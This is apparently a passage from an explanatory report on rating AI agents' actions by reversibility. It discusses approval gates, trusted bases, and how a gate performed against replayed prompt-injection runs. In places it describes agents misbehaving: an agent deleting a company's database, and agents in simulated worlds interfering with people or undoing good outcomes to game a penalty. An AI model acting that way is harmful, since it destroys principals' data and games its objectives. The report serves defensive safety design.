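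At the shop, the backward search finds the pipeline, the database administrator and perhaps the hosting company's support desk. The refund agent can email the administrator and the support desk. The shop can ask the hosting company whether its support desk would delete a customer's database in response to an email.

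## What makes an effect irreversible

The map of what the refund agent can affect includes effects the shop could put right in a minute and others it could never put right. To tell them apart, the reviewer has to decide what counts as putting an effect right, who must be able to do it, and how soon.

### A definition in steps

Automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, offers an exact starting point. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, describe a state as the set of facts that are true in it. An action adds some facts and deletes others. Write a[s] for the state that action a produces from state s. The action is uniformly reversible over a set of states S if there is one sequence of further actions π such that

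π[a[s]] = s for every s in S where a is possible.

Whether an effect is reversible depends on which starting states S contains. Suppose the refund agent can set and clear a "goodwill" flag on a customer's record. If S contains only records without the flag, setting it is reversible, because clearing it restores the original state. If S also contains records that already had the flag, no single sequence of actions restores them all, because clearing the flag would be wrong for customers who had it before. Someone who had noted which customers had the flag beforehand could still correct every record, so reversal in practice often depends on having saved the earlier state.

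Even in this simple model, it is hard to compute whether an action is reversible. The problem is NP-complete when the reverse sequence has limited length and must work from every state, so no known algorithm solves all large cases quickly.

The planning definition leaves out who performs the reversal and how much time and resources it takes, and a safety review needs this information. An effect is irreversible for a given principal, within a given time and with given resources, if no available sequence of actions restores everything that matters.

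The definition includes the principal because someone else may hold the power to restore the earlier state. Railway recovered the PocketOS database, but PocketOS could not have done so alone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the principal must already be able to write it back without another person's intervention, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet only the first condition. If the shop's hosting contract required the provider to restore a deleted database within four hours, the shop could reasonably count asking the provider as an available action, but the safety case would then rely on the provider.

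An undo counts as "available" only if it works in practice. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe a program that works out an undo sequence before it lets an agent act, but they warn that the sequence is a hypothesis, not proof that recovery will succeed. Waghmare and Sufi found an example in Git, which many developers use to track versions of their code. The documented way to undo a commit did not restore everything they measured if the commit was made during a merge.

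Time and cost matter because the same effect can cost more to undo later. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the example of an agent that shops for a user, where every action costs 1 except returning an item, which costs 10. Before the item ships, the agent can undo the order and have the item back in the cart by cancelling, searching again and adding the item, for a total cost of 3. After the item ships, the agent has to return it instead of cancelling, and the total is 12. With a cost limit of 5, the order is reversible only until it ships.

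These totals assume the item is still in stock. If it sells out before the agent adds it, the agent has to search again, perhaps many times. Canonaco and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak budget, which is the cost of the cheapest recovery that could work, from a strong budget, which is the most that a guaranteed recovery could cost. Placing the order has a weak budget of 12, but their recovery plan has no finite worst-case cost. Their model contains no probabilities, so it cannot give average costs, but if each attempt to add the item had an even chance of success, undoing the order would cost 5 on average before shipping and 14 afterwards. They suggest an agent should consider asking a person before it takes any action that lacks an acceptable strong budget.

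Without the words "everything that matters", no effect would count as reversible, because time would still have passed and the logs would have new entries. The principal has to decide which differences are acceptable. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, deleting a new database table left behind an empty internal table that the software uses for numbering. The shop would probably ignore that, but a gap in the invoice numbers might matter to its accountant. It is best to list what matters before looking at particular effects, because a team that does so afterwards may be tempted to leave out whatever it cannot restore.

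### Real actions and compensation

Database designers had to deal with irreversible actions early, because a program can fail halfway through its work. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a transaction as a group of actions that either all take effect or leave no trace. One way to do this is to log the old and new value of each record. If the transaction fails, the system restores the old values from the log.

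Gray divides actions into three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a scratch file, need no undoing. Protected actions, such as ordinary changes to a database, can be undone and must be if the transaction fails. Real actions, such as operating a cash dispenser or an aeroplane's wings, cannot be undone. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, he gave the further example of drilling a hole in a piece of metal. He illustrates the difference between protected and real actions with Theseus, who can undo his entry into the Labyrinth by following a thread back out but cannot undo killing the Minotaur.

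A system cannot undo a real action, so Gray proposes delaying it until the transaction commits, meaning that its outcome is final. Until then, the system only records the intended action in its log, and it discards the entry if the transaction fails. Each entry has a number, so a system that restarts after a crash can recognise duplicates and avoid paying the same refund twice.

Designers of systems that recover from crashes follow a similar rule, called output commit, which requires a system to safely store the state behind a message before sending it. Otherwise the refund agent's server could send a customer a promise of €150, crash, and restart from a saved state with no record of the promise. The "undo send" button in an email program also relies on waiting. The program holds each message for some seconds, during which the button can cancel it.

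Some tasks take too long for this. Gray's example is a travel agent who books flights, a car and a hotel. Each company treats its booking as final, so if the customer cancels the trip, the agent has to reverse each booking with what Gray calls a compensating transaction, such as a cancellation. He proposes that each step record, as it finishes, which compensating transaction would reverse it. If all else fails, that transaction might send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

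Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem developed this idea in *Sagas* (1987). A saga is a long transaction divided into smaller ones, each of which takes effect as soon as it completes. If the saga cannot finish, compensating transactions make up for the steps already taken. The refund agent's work on a ticket could be a saga with three steps: reserve a replacement item, refund the difference in price, and email the customer. The email should come last because the shop can release the item and may be able to recover the money, but it can't take back an email the customer has read.

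*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) explains why compensating for an action differs from restoring the earlier state. When a customer returns goods, the shop cancels the sale, but the sale may already have triggered an order to the supplier and added her to a mailing list. The shop's policy determines whether she gets cash or store credit and whether the supplier's order stands. The paper also requires that a compensating transaction, once begun, always finish, because a half-completed one could leave the records worse than the original mistake did.

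Writers disagree about whether "irreversible" should include effects that someone can compensate for. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) puts these effects in a separate class. It treats a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction, and a settled payment as irreversible. By the definition above, the email is irreversible too, since a correction doesn't restore the earlier state. Compensation can greatly reduce the damage, so the reviewer should record it in a separate entry.

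### Which state to restore

"Restore" can mean returning to the state before the action or to the state that would exist now if the action had never happened. The two states differ if anyone else has made changes since the action.

Suppose a customer has €100 in store credit, the refund agent wrongly adds €50, and the customer then spends €30. Her balance is now €120. Restoring the old balance would give her €100 and erase the deduction for her purchase. Subtracting €50 gives her €70, the balance she would have had without the mistake. Gray makes the same point about two transactions that update one record: undoing the first should leave the second in place. He notes that this is easy with additions and subtractions, because their order doesn't affect the result, and that nobody knew how far the method would generalise.

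Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo an agent's edit to a file. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased a colleague's later work. The second method restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file after the agent did. This protected later work, but it left the agent's edit in place whenever someone had changed the file. Merging the versions kept the colleague's work if the edits were in separate paragraphs, but someone had to decide how to resolve overlapping edits. Restoring a backup over later work therefore creates a new irreversible effect, unless someone saved the later version first.

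Korth and colleagues call compensation sound if it leaves the system in the same state as if the original transaction had never run. They give an example of unsound compensation. A flight has 100 seats, of which 95 are taken. One transaction reserves the last five, a second requests three and is refused, and the first is then cancelled. The count of reserved seats returns to 95, but without the first reservation, the group of three would have been on the flight. Korth and colleagues find this outcome acceptable for an airline, but it might not be acceptable for a shop whose agent reserved the last heaters by mistake and turned away customers in January.

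### Measuring what an action closes off

Researchers who train agents by reward have tried to put a number on irreversibility, so that they can penalise it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start with the reachability of state y from state x:

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps from x to y, E is the expected value, and γ is at most 1. With γ below 1, states that take longer to reach score lower. With γ = 1, R is simply the highest achievable probability of ever getting to y.

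The obvious penalty is 1 − R(s; b), where s is the current state and b is a baseline state chosen for comparison. It equals 1 as soon as the baseline is out of reach, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where the sum runs over every state x in S, and |S| is the number of states.

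Suppose a database holds three customer records, each either present or permanently deleted. With γ = 1, all eight possible states are reachable while every record exists. Deleting one record puts four states out of reach, so d = 1/2. Deleting two gives 3/4, and deleting all three gives 7/8. The simpler penalty is 1 in every case. Relative reachability grows with the damage but levels off quickly. In general, deleting k records gives 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, so the tenth deletion adds less than a thousandth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could help, but someone would have to choose or learn the weights.

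The choice of baseline can also produce strange behaviour. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent other people from making changes. In one small simulated world, agents with the relative reachability penalty took a dish off a sushi conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. An agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke collected its reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

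Their solution compares each state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action, and projects both forward to catch delayed effects. Combined with relative reachability, this avoided the bad behaviour in their tests. But the test worlds were tiny grids, and the exact measure compares all pairs of states, which is impractical for anything much larger. A reviewer can still use the same baseline. For the refund agent, the fair comparison is usually with the shop as it would have been without the agent's action, including orders customers placed in the meantime.

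### Hard cases

A sent email is irreversible once someone has read it. Deleting the message may restore the recipient's inbox, but she will still know what it said. Whether this matters depends on the content. If the agent sends a customer her own receipt twice, nothing important changes, but if it sends her another customer's complaint, the shop can only apologise and ask her to delete it.

If someone copies the deployment key and the shop revokes it twenty minutes later, the copy stops working, but revocation doesn't undo anything the holder has already done. In those twenty minutes, the holder may have downloaded customer records or used the key to create a second one that the revocation doesn't cover. The reviewer should therefore identify what someone could do with the key and judge separately whether each effect can be undone.

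Reversing a refund can fully restore the shop's position without restoring the customer's. Suppose the agent refunds €150 to the wrong customer, and the payment company lets the shop reverse the payment within ten days. The shop's balance returns to what it would have been. But if the customer has already spent the money in good faith, the reversal may leave her overdrawn and owing her bank a fee. The definition refers to what the principal can do, but "everything that matters" can include losses to other people, which a review of only the shop's accounts would miss.

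The last case is a large number of small changes, each of which the shop could undo. In the planning model, such a series is always reversible, because one can undo the changes in reverse order. In practice, undoing them all can take too long. Suppose the refund agent changes the delivery address on 10,000 open orders in one night, and a clerk needs three minutes to correct each. Correcting them all would take 500 hours. If the parcels leave after two eight-hour days, five clerks will have corrected only 1,600 orders, and the other 8,400 will go to the wrong addresses.

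A score for individual actions can miss how hard it is to undo many of them. Kang and colleagues give a sequence of undo steps the score of its weakest step, so one impossible step gives the whole sequence a score of zero. But a sequence of ten thousand steps that each score 0.9 also scores 0.9. The shop could make the whole series reversible by logging the old addresses and testing a script that restores them, so that the work of recovery no longer depends on the number of orders.

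### Severe, costly, slow and hard to detect

Whether an effect is irreversible is separate from how bad it is. Sending a thank-you email twice is irreversible but trivial. If the agent switches off the payment page in December, one setting turns it on again, but each hour of the outage may cost the shop thousands of euros. The lost sales are irreversible, so the reviewer should list them as a separate effect from the outage. Waghmare and Sufi likewise warn against using reversibility as a substitute for judging severity, since an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

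An effect that can be repaired counts as irreversible only if the repair would exceed the stated limits on time or cost. Suppose the shop could rebuild its customer records from bank statements and old emails in six weeks for €80,000. Losing the records is reversible if the limits are two months and €100,000, but irreversible if they are one week and €10,000. Calling an effect "reversible" therefore means little without stating the limits, which should reflect how long the shop could trade without its records.

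Detection matters because an undo window usually opens when the action happens, not when someone notices it. Railway now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. If an agent deletes one at 6 p.m. on Friday and the staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday, they are 15 hours too late to restore it. Better monitoring can make an effect like this reversible without any change to the agent or its tools.

### Why irreversibility earns extra weight

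In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and Claude Henry (*Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*) independently made the argument economists now call option value. If a decision-maker expects to learn something useful later, an irreversible choice has an extra disadvantage, because it removes the chance to act on what she learns. This holds even if she doesn't mind risk.

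Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 otherwise. Waiting costs 1 and reveals which case holds.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, with a permanent loss if it goes badly | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 | 4 |
| Wait, then act only in the good case | 0.9 × 10 − 1 | 8 |
| Act now, and undo a bad result for a total cost of 2 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 | 8.8 |

Waiting has twice the expected value of acting at once. A reviewer who looked only at the value of acting at once would still approve it, because that value is positive. But if the shop can undo a bad result cheaply, holding the action for approval would waste money.

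Both choices give the same gain in the good case, so waiting is better exactly when the expected loss from acting (here 0.1 × 50 = 5) is greater than the loss from waiting. If the bad case had a probability of 1% instead of 10%, the expected loss from acting would be 0.5 and acting at once would be better, even though the loss would still be permanent. A permanent loss of only 2 would also give 8.8. Irreversibility therefore deserves extra weight only when the remaining loss is large and waiting would reveal something.

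A supervisor rarely catches every bad case. If she catches a fraction q of them and never stops a good one, waiting for her approval is worth 3 + 5q. Acting at once is worth 4, so waiting is better only if she catches more than a fifth of the bad cases. If she catches none, waiting is worth 3.

### When doing nothing is irreversible

Waiting often closes off some choices, although the option-value argument assumes that it keeps them all open. Suppose a customer writes on a Friday evening that the heater she bought has started to smoke. An email warning every buyer is irreversible, and if her report is false, the shop will lose sales. But if the shop waits until Monday to send the warning, a fire could happen first. In the numerical example, a 10% chance that the delay causes a permanent loss of 50 would reduce the value of waiting from 8 to 3, which is less than the value of acting at once.

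Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar problem with using inaction as a baseline. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, almost anything the agent does looks harmless, so a penalty based on that comparison would not discourage it from spilling coffee in the car.

There is still a case for caution about irreversible actions, but the objection means the reviewer has to examine a hold as closely as the action it delays. In the heater example, the agent could immediately take the product off sale, which one setting reverses, and tell the customer to unplug the heater. It could refer the warning email for other buyers to a named person on call, with a one-hour deadline and a decision made in advance about whether to send the email if she doesn't answer.

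## Rating actions by whether they can be undone

The software that allows or blocks the refund agent's requests has to decide immediately, so a reviewer works out in advance what the shop could restore after each action and rates the action accordingly. When the agent makes a request, the software looks up the rating.

### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes, each with a suggested policy.

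| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back a recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to a state the principal accepts, at a limited and predictable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
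| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | The call discloses something, destroys it for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or make up for | Never act alone |

An action is rated R1 only if it meets all three conditions for exact restoration. If it fails any of them, it belongs in a higher class. A call with several effects is rated by its worst effect. An unrated tool gets R4 unless the company trusts the tool's own description of its effects, so forgetting to rate a tool usually leads to unnecessary approval requests rather than unnoticed damage.

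A tool's basic rating reflects the worst it can do, and rules about its arguments can lower the rating for particular calls. Each rule should cover only a narrow form of call that is known to be harmless. For example, a rule shouldn't lower the rating of every database command that starts with SELECT, which normally reads data, because the command may call a function that changes something. A company can also lower a rating if its software saves the earlier state before each call, but not if the call discloses information, because restoring the earlier state doesn't undo a disclosure.

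By these criteria, the refund agent's tools would probably come out as follows.

| Tool | Class | Reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | R0 | Nothing changes | R1 if reading marks a ticket as read and the agent can reset the mark |
| Refund up to €200 | R3 | Staff have to ask the payment company to reverse it | R4 if the company allows no reversals |
| Send email | R4 | An outsider reads it | Possibly lower for listed staff addresses |
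| Write to the notes store | R1 | The store keeps old versions, which the agent can restore | Higher if a script or another agent acts on the notes |
| Send work to the coding agent | R4 | The build it triggers may delete the database | Lower if the pipeline no longer holds the key |
| Ask the supervisor | R1 | The agent can withdraw the request | Higher if free text on the form could lead her to change an account |

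Most of these ratings depend on facts outside the tool, so the reviewer needs the map of the agent's reach before assigning them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which grades twelve kinds of action, counts opening a pull request (a proposal to change code) as reversible. That rating is reasonable in most companies but wrong at the shop while its pipeline has the key. The paper also gives delegation its own class, "amplifying", which fits the coding agent well because the effect of delegating depends on what the receiver can do.

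### Do the ratings agree?

Waghmare and Sufi built a registry of 536 tools on 20 servers and labeled each tool with one of their classes, using AI to help draft and check the labels. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 (21.5%) in R4, the top class. More than half of the tools that change anything are in R4. The labels are drafts, and the servers are not a random sample.

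The Model Context Protocol, the standard these servers use, lets a supplier attach hints to a tool, such as whether it is read-only, can destroy data or deals with the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi used the hints to class read-only tools as R0, other tools that deal with the outside world as R4, and the rest as R3 if destructive and R1 if not.

Of the 481 tools that could be compared, 118 got a different class from the hints than from the registry, with 85 rated higher and 33 lower. If a company required approval for tools rated R2 or above, relying on the hints would let 14 tools classed as irreversible in the registry run without approval. Either set of labels may be wrong in a given case, but the hints also cannot express compensation, so no tool could get R2 from them.

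Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools. He rated the first nine one at a time and approved AI-proposed ratings for 139 more in batches. He left two unrated for lack of evidence. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower.

| Registry class | Tools reviewed | Same class in the review |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 18 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

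The overall match of about 51% is low partly because he reviewed every tool in the two smallest classes, R1 and R2. If each class's match rate held across the whole registry, about 74% of the labels would match. The result for R1 is more worrying, because agents can use R1 tools to change things without approval, and the review moved 30 of the 31 tools to a class that requires it.

Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who can undo a change and whether outsiders might see it before it is undone. A reviewer should write those assumptions beside each rating. The exercise can't show how well independent raters would agree, because one coauthor did all the rating and saw the AI's suggestions for most of it. Some of those suggestions were wrong. For example, the AI proposed R0 for a browser search tool because it missed an option that writes the results to a file.

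### What a gate based on the classes would stop

To test the classes in practice, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of one model from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two public benchmarks and counted the points where a gate would have paused the agent to ask for approval. Of these runs, 949 contained a planted instruction, and the attack succeeded in 47. They could link 29 of the 47 successes to a particular action.

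Once the agent has read data, their gate, the session guard, raises the rating to R4 for any call that could send data out, unless the company has approved the destination. Such calls can include fetching a web page, because the requested address may contain private data.

| Rule | Attack actions paused, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 benign runs | Successful benign runs with no request, of 770 |
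|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Ask about every write | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |
| Session guard, with web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 | 119 |

The guard's whole advantage over the read/write rule depends on treating web reading as a way for data to leak. All 11 additional cases came from one simulated workplace, modelled on the messaging service Slack. The result is a good reason to check where an agent's web requests go, but it is weak evidence for the five classes, because a read/write rule that treated web requests the same way might have done as well.

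A gate that paused every call would also have scored 29 out of 29, so the number of interruptions matters too. The guard would have asked a person about 22% of the 8,761 calls in benign runs, and would have interrupted 651 of the 770 successful runs at least once. It would have asked only nine more times than the read/write rule, but both ask often. The replay can't show how many attacks a person would have refused, or what the agent would have tried next.

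### Testing whether the undo works

An R1 or R2 rating is a prediction that some recovery procedure will work, and a reviewer can test that prediction. Waghmare and Sufi tested six tools for Git and the database program SQLite in 16 scenarios, each with two sample texts. In an ordinary case, the documented undo command for a Git commit restored everything they measured. When a colleague had committed work after the agent, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the end of the branch and left the agent's commit in place.

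Comparing a system with its starting state can miss damage caused by an undo. In one database test, the agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so the undo would have passed a simple test even though the other person's row was lost. Restoring a saved copy of a file likewise erased a colleague's later work in all eight tests that included such work.

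In another test, a tool changed a row and made the change final before reporting back, so a later rollback command had nothing to undo. Saving the old value beforehand solved this by letting a different command write it back. That command restored the value in simple cases and, by design, did nothing if someone had changed the row since.

The same action can also deserve different ratings on different machines. After the researchers closed a browser tab containing unsaved text, the browser's restore function recovered the contents of a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text in a rich editor, which allows formatting. The setups differed in other ways too, so the choice of browser may not explain the difference.

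Waghmare and Sufi chose these scenarios to test particular claims, so the results don't show how often undoing works in general. They also made the edits one after another, so the scenarios don't cover a colleague saving a file during the recovery.

### Scores instead of classes

POLAR, the program by Kang and colleagues, gives an action a score from 0 to 1. A person first records, for each tool that changes something, how to undo its effect. Before the agent acts, POLAR looks for a sequence of undo steps and scores each one, using the author's confidence w that the record is right:

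- An exact undo scores w.
- A change that the same tool can reverse scores w if the conditions for reversing it hold, and 0 otherwise.
- A compensating step scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss is a fraction set in advance.
- An action scores 0 if it uses something up for good or has an effect outside the system.

The weakest step sets the overall score, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80. With w = 0.9, a compensation that loses 10% scores 0.81 and passes, while one that loses 15% scores 0.765 and fails. The score combines uncertainty and loss in one number, so an exact undo that the author is 81% sure of gets the same score as a compensation that is certain to work but loses 19%, even though the reviewer should test the undo and plan for the compensation's loss.

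Kang and colleagues tried POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telephone company. It raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. For four of the six models, the airline score rose by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the retail score fell for five of the six, in one case from 0.455 to 0.213. In the retail tests, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods because it counted them as outside effects, though many customers presumably had good reason to ask for them.

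Even the airline gains may not come from the reversibility score. A separate test with one model used a version of POLAR that treated an action as reversible only if another tool could undo it exactly. The airline system had no such tools, so this version blocked nearly every change, yet it gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The task score also measures completed work rather than prevented harm, so these results give little reason to prefer POLAR to a program that refuses most changes.

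A strict version of this gate would be self-defeating for the refund agent. It could stop the agent from asking its supervisor for help, because POLAR's guidance gives handing a case to a person a score of 0. A low reversibility rating is often a reason to ask someone, but it is seldom enough reason to forbid the action.

Zhai and colleagues use four classes for a different purpose, to work out how easily an agent can adapt when its user changes her mind halfway through a task. The table compares the three schemes.

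| | Waghmare and Sufi | Kang and colleagues | Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | R0 | Not scored | Idempotent |
| Exact undo | R1 | w | Reversible |
| Compensation | R2 | w × (1 − loss) | Compensable |
| Recovery needs a person | R3 | No separate level | No separate class |
| No recovery | R4 | 0 | Irreversible |
| Email to a customer | R4 | 0 | Compensable |

Treating an email as compensable suits Zhai and colleagues' purpose, because a user who changes a dinner booking may need only a correction. Their classes help an agent change course. In tests with simulated tools, one method went back only as far as the first compensable or irreversible step that conflicted with the new instructions. It discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again, and the results were of about the same quality.

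Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio ρ, the share of an agent's tools that either change nothing or have an exact undo. They claim that a run of n actions will include at least (1 − ρ)n costly or irreversible ones on average. That doesn't follow from the definition, because an agent may use some tools far more than others. If only two of the refund agent's six tools counted towards ρ, the formula would predict at least 20 costly or irreversible actions in every 30. But the agent might read tickets 28 times, send one email and pay one refund.

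### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured what agents do rather than which tools they have. Claude classified a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, using the instructions and conversation that preceded each call. It found that 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

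The 73% is probably too high. When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said a call had no human involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Humans were involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks and 87% on the simplest.

The 0.8% could be too high, because some calls came from tests with no real consequences and Anthropic could not separate those from real work. It could also be too low, because Anthropic could not link calls into sessions or see most of what its customers' systems did next. A proposed change to the shop's code would probably look reversible in such data, even if it set off the deletion of the database. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, such as coding agents that edit one file after another, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls.

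This figure doesn't conflict with the 21.5% of tools in R4, because a registry counts each tool once however often agents use it. The share of calls that are irreversible is

Σ fᵢqᵢ,

where fᵢ is the share of all calls that go to tool i, and qᵢ is the share of that tool's calls that are irreversible. Suppose R4 tools receive 4% of calls, and a fifth of those calls do something irreversible. The result is 0.8%, whether R4 tools make up 5% of the list or 50%. The value of qᵢ can be well below 1 because the registry rates a tool by its worst use, while Anthropic classified the particular call.

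Other data also show that the tools developers publish differ from the tools people use. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, found that software tools made up 67% of the agent tools in public repositories but 90% of downloads. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, since they don't show whether an agent ever called the tool. Stein also found that tools that change things rose from 27% to 65% of use in the 16 months to February 2026. Most of these tools do medium-stakes work such as editing files. Because use is changing this quickly, an average measured early in 2026 may already be out of date.

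At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would perform about 80 irreversible acts in ten days. If the calls were independent, a task of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible act.

If people were involved equally often in reversible and irreversible calls, 27% of the 80, or about 22, would happen with no human involved. But companies may well supervise the irreversible ones more closely, which would make the number lower. A company can find its own figure by counting the irreversible calls in its logs that had no human involved.

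The share of irreversible calls also doesn't show how much harm they do. Most of the 80 might be routine emails, but the PocketOS deletion was a single call. An agent's rate can be far from the average. If the refund agent makes 20 calls per ticket and ends each ticket with an email to the customer, at least 5% of its calls are irreversible, or 500 in every 10,000.

The policy suggested for R4 would require a person to approve every one of those emails. The shop could reasonably make an exception for a standard reply that goes to the address on the order and contains only that customer's own details. The reply would still be irreversible and keep its R4 rating, but the supervisor could spend her time on the emails that go anywhere else.

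## Which components the safety argument trusts

An exception for standard replies works only if something recognises them correctly. The shop relies on whatever compares the address with the one on the order, whether that is a program or the agent's model. The reviewer has to find every component that a safety claim depends on in this way, because those are the ones that need evidence.

### Trusted and trustworthy

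A component is trusted if its failure could make a safety claim false. It is trustworthy if there is good reason to expect it to behave as the claim requires. Neither implies the other. A shop that lets a model choose who receives its emails is trusting the model, even if everyone at the shop thinks the model is unreliable. Although "trusted" is praise in ordinary speech, a trusted component weakens a safety case until someone produces evidence that it is trustworthy.

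An analysis can look reassuring because it leaves out a trusted component. The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Patients' safety depended on its software. Lecture slides by Jackson (2010) recount that the manufacturer's 1983 fault tree, a diagram of the ways the machine could fail, did not include the software but still put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. Later investigators found timing errors in the software and a lack of interlocks, which are devices that block a dangerous setting.

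### The reference monitor

The idea of isolating the trusted part of a computer goes back to a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, considered a malicious user who has a legitimate account and writes a program to take over the operating system. His remedy was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. He set three requirements for the hardware and software that carry out the check:

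- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every attempt.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Because of the second requirement, Anderson counts any program exempt from the check as part of the security apparatus, so it too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

He applied the requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs needed GCOS III to read and write files, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check suspended. The hardware check alone therefore failed the second requirement. Counting GCOS III as part of the check didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Several teams had already broken into GCOS III.

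The US Department of Defense built on this work in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, or Orange Book. According to the National Computer Security Center's *Guidelines for Writing Trusted Facility Manuals*, the criteria first appeared in August 1983 and became a Defense Department standard in December 1985. "Trusted computing base" is their term for all the hardware and software that enforces a system's security policy. Designers should arrange the system so that nothing outside the base can break the policy, however it behaves. If they add security to a finished system, the base may include nearly the whole system, and evaluators then have little evidence except tests.

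### A trusted base for each claim

A computer has one trusted computing base, which enforces all its security rules. Kang and Jackson (2010), in *Dependability Arguments with Trusted Bases*, instead give each requirement its own trusted base, a set of components whose correct behaviour is enough to make that requirement true. The set can include people, business procedures and equipment as well as software, and its members can be scattered across the system. If TB(r) is the trusted base for requirement r, and OK is the set of components that behave as specified and requirements that hold, the argument has the form

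TB(r) ⊆ OK ⇒ r ∈ OK.

Components outside TB(r) may do anything. In a more traditional argument, every requirement follows from the assumption that every component works, so the argument doesn't show which requirements would still hold if a component failed.

Kang and Jackson's main example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. In the simplest design, a correct copy depends on five components: two file systems, two transfer programs and the network. In a better design, the sending program also computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents. The receiving program saves the file, reads it back, computes its own hash and compares the two hashes. Kang and Jackson first proposed that, in this design, the two transfer programs would be enough to guarantee that the copy is either correct or reported as faulty.

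Kang and Jackson then used an automated checker to search for cases where both programs worked but the requirement still failed. In one case, the sender's file system supplied the wrong file at the start, so both hashes matched the wrong contents. They therefore added the sender's file system to the base. In another, the network lost part of the file and the receiver's file system happened to misread the damaged copy as the original. They judged this too unlikely to matter, and recorded an assumption that it would not happen instead of adding another component. The checker tries every case up to a chosen size, so finding no failures is good evidence, but not proof, that none exist.

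The same system needs a larger trusted base if a mismatch must always mean a faulty copy. Damage to the hash in transit can cause a false alarm about a perfect copy, so this requirement depends on all five components. With the three-component base, the better design guarantees only that failures will be noticed, not that the copy will succeed.

Counting the trusted components isn't enough, as a comparison of two voting systems shows. With ordinary optical scanning, a correct result depends on the check-in desk, the voters, the scanner and the election official. The scanner was trusted but not trustworthy, because researchers had shown that existing scanners were open to attack. A newer system, Scantegrity, publishes enough data for anyone to recount the votes. It also has four trusted components, but a tabulating program and an auditor replace the scanner and the official. Kang and Jackson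 have more confidence in this set because any interested person can do the tabulating or the auditing. But voters have to do more, because they must check that their ballots appear in the published results.

### Finding the base

For an AI agent, a reviewer can find the trusted base by hand, starting from the map of what the agent can reach.

1. State the claim precisely.
2. Take each component in turn, including people, and suppose that it does anything its connections allow while everything else works. If the claim could then fail, keep the component.
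3. Suppose that everything not on the list misbehaves at once. If the claim could still fail, add a component and repeat this step.

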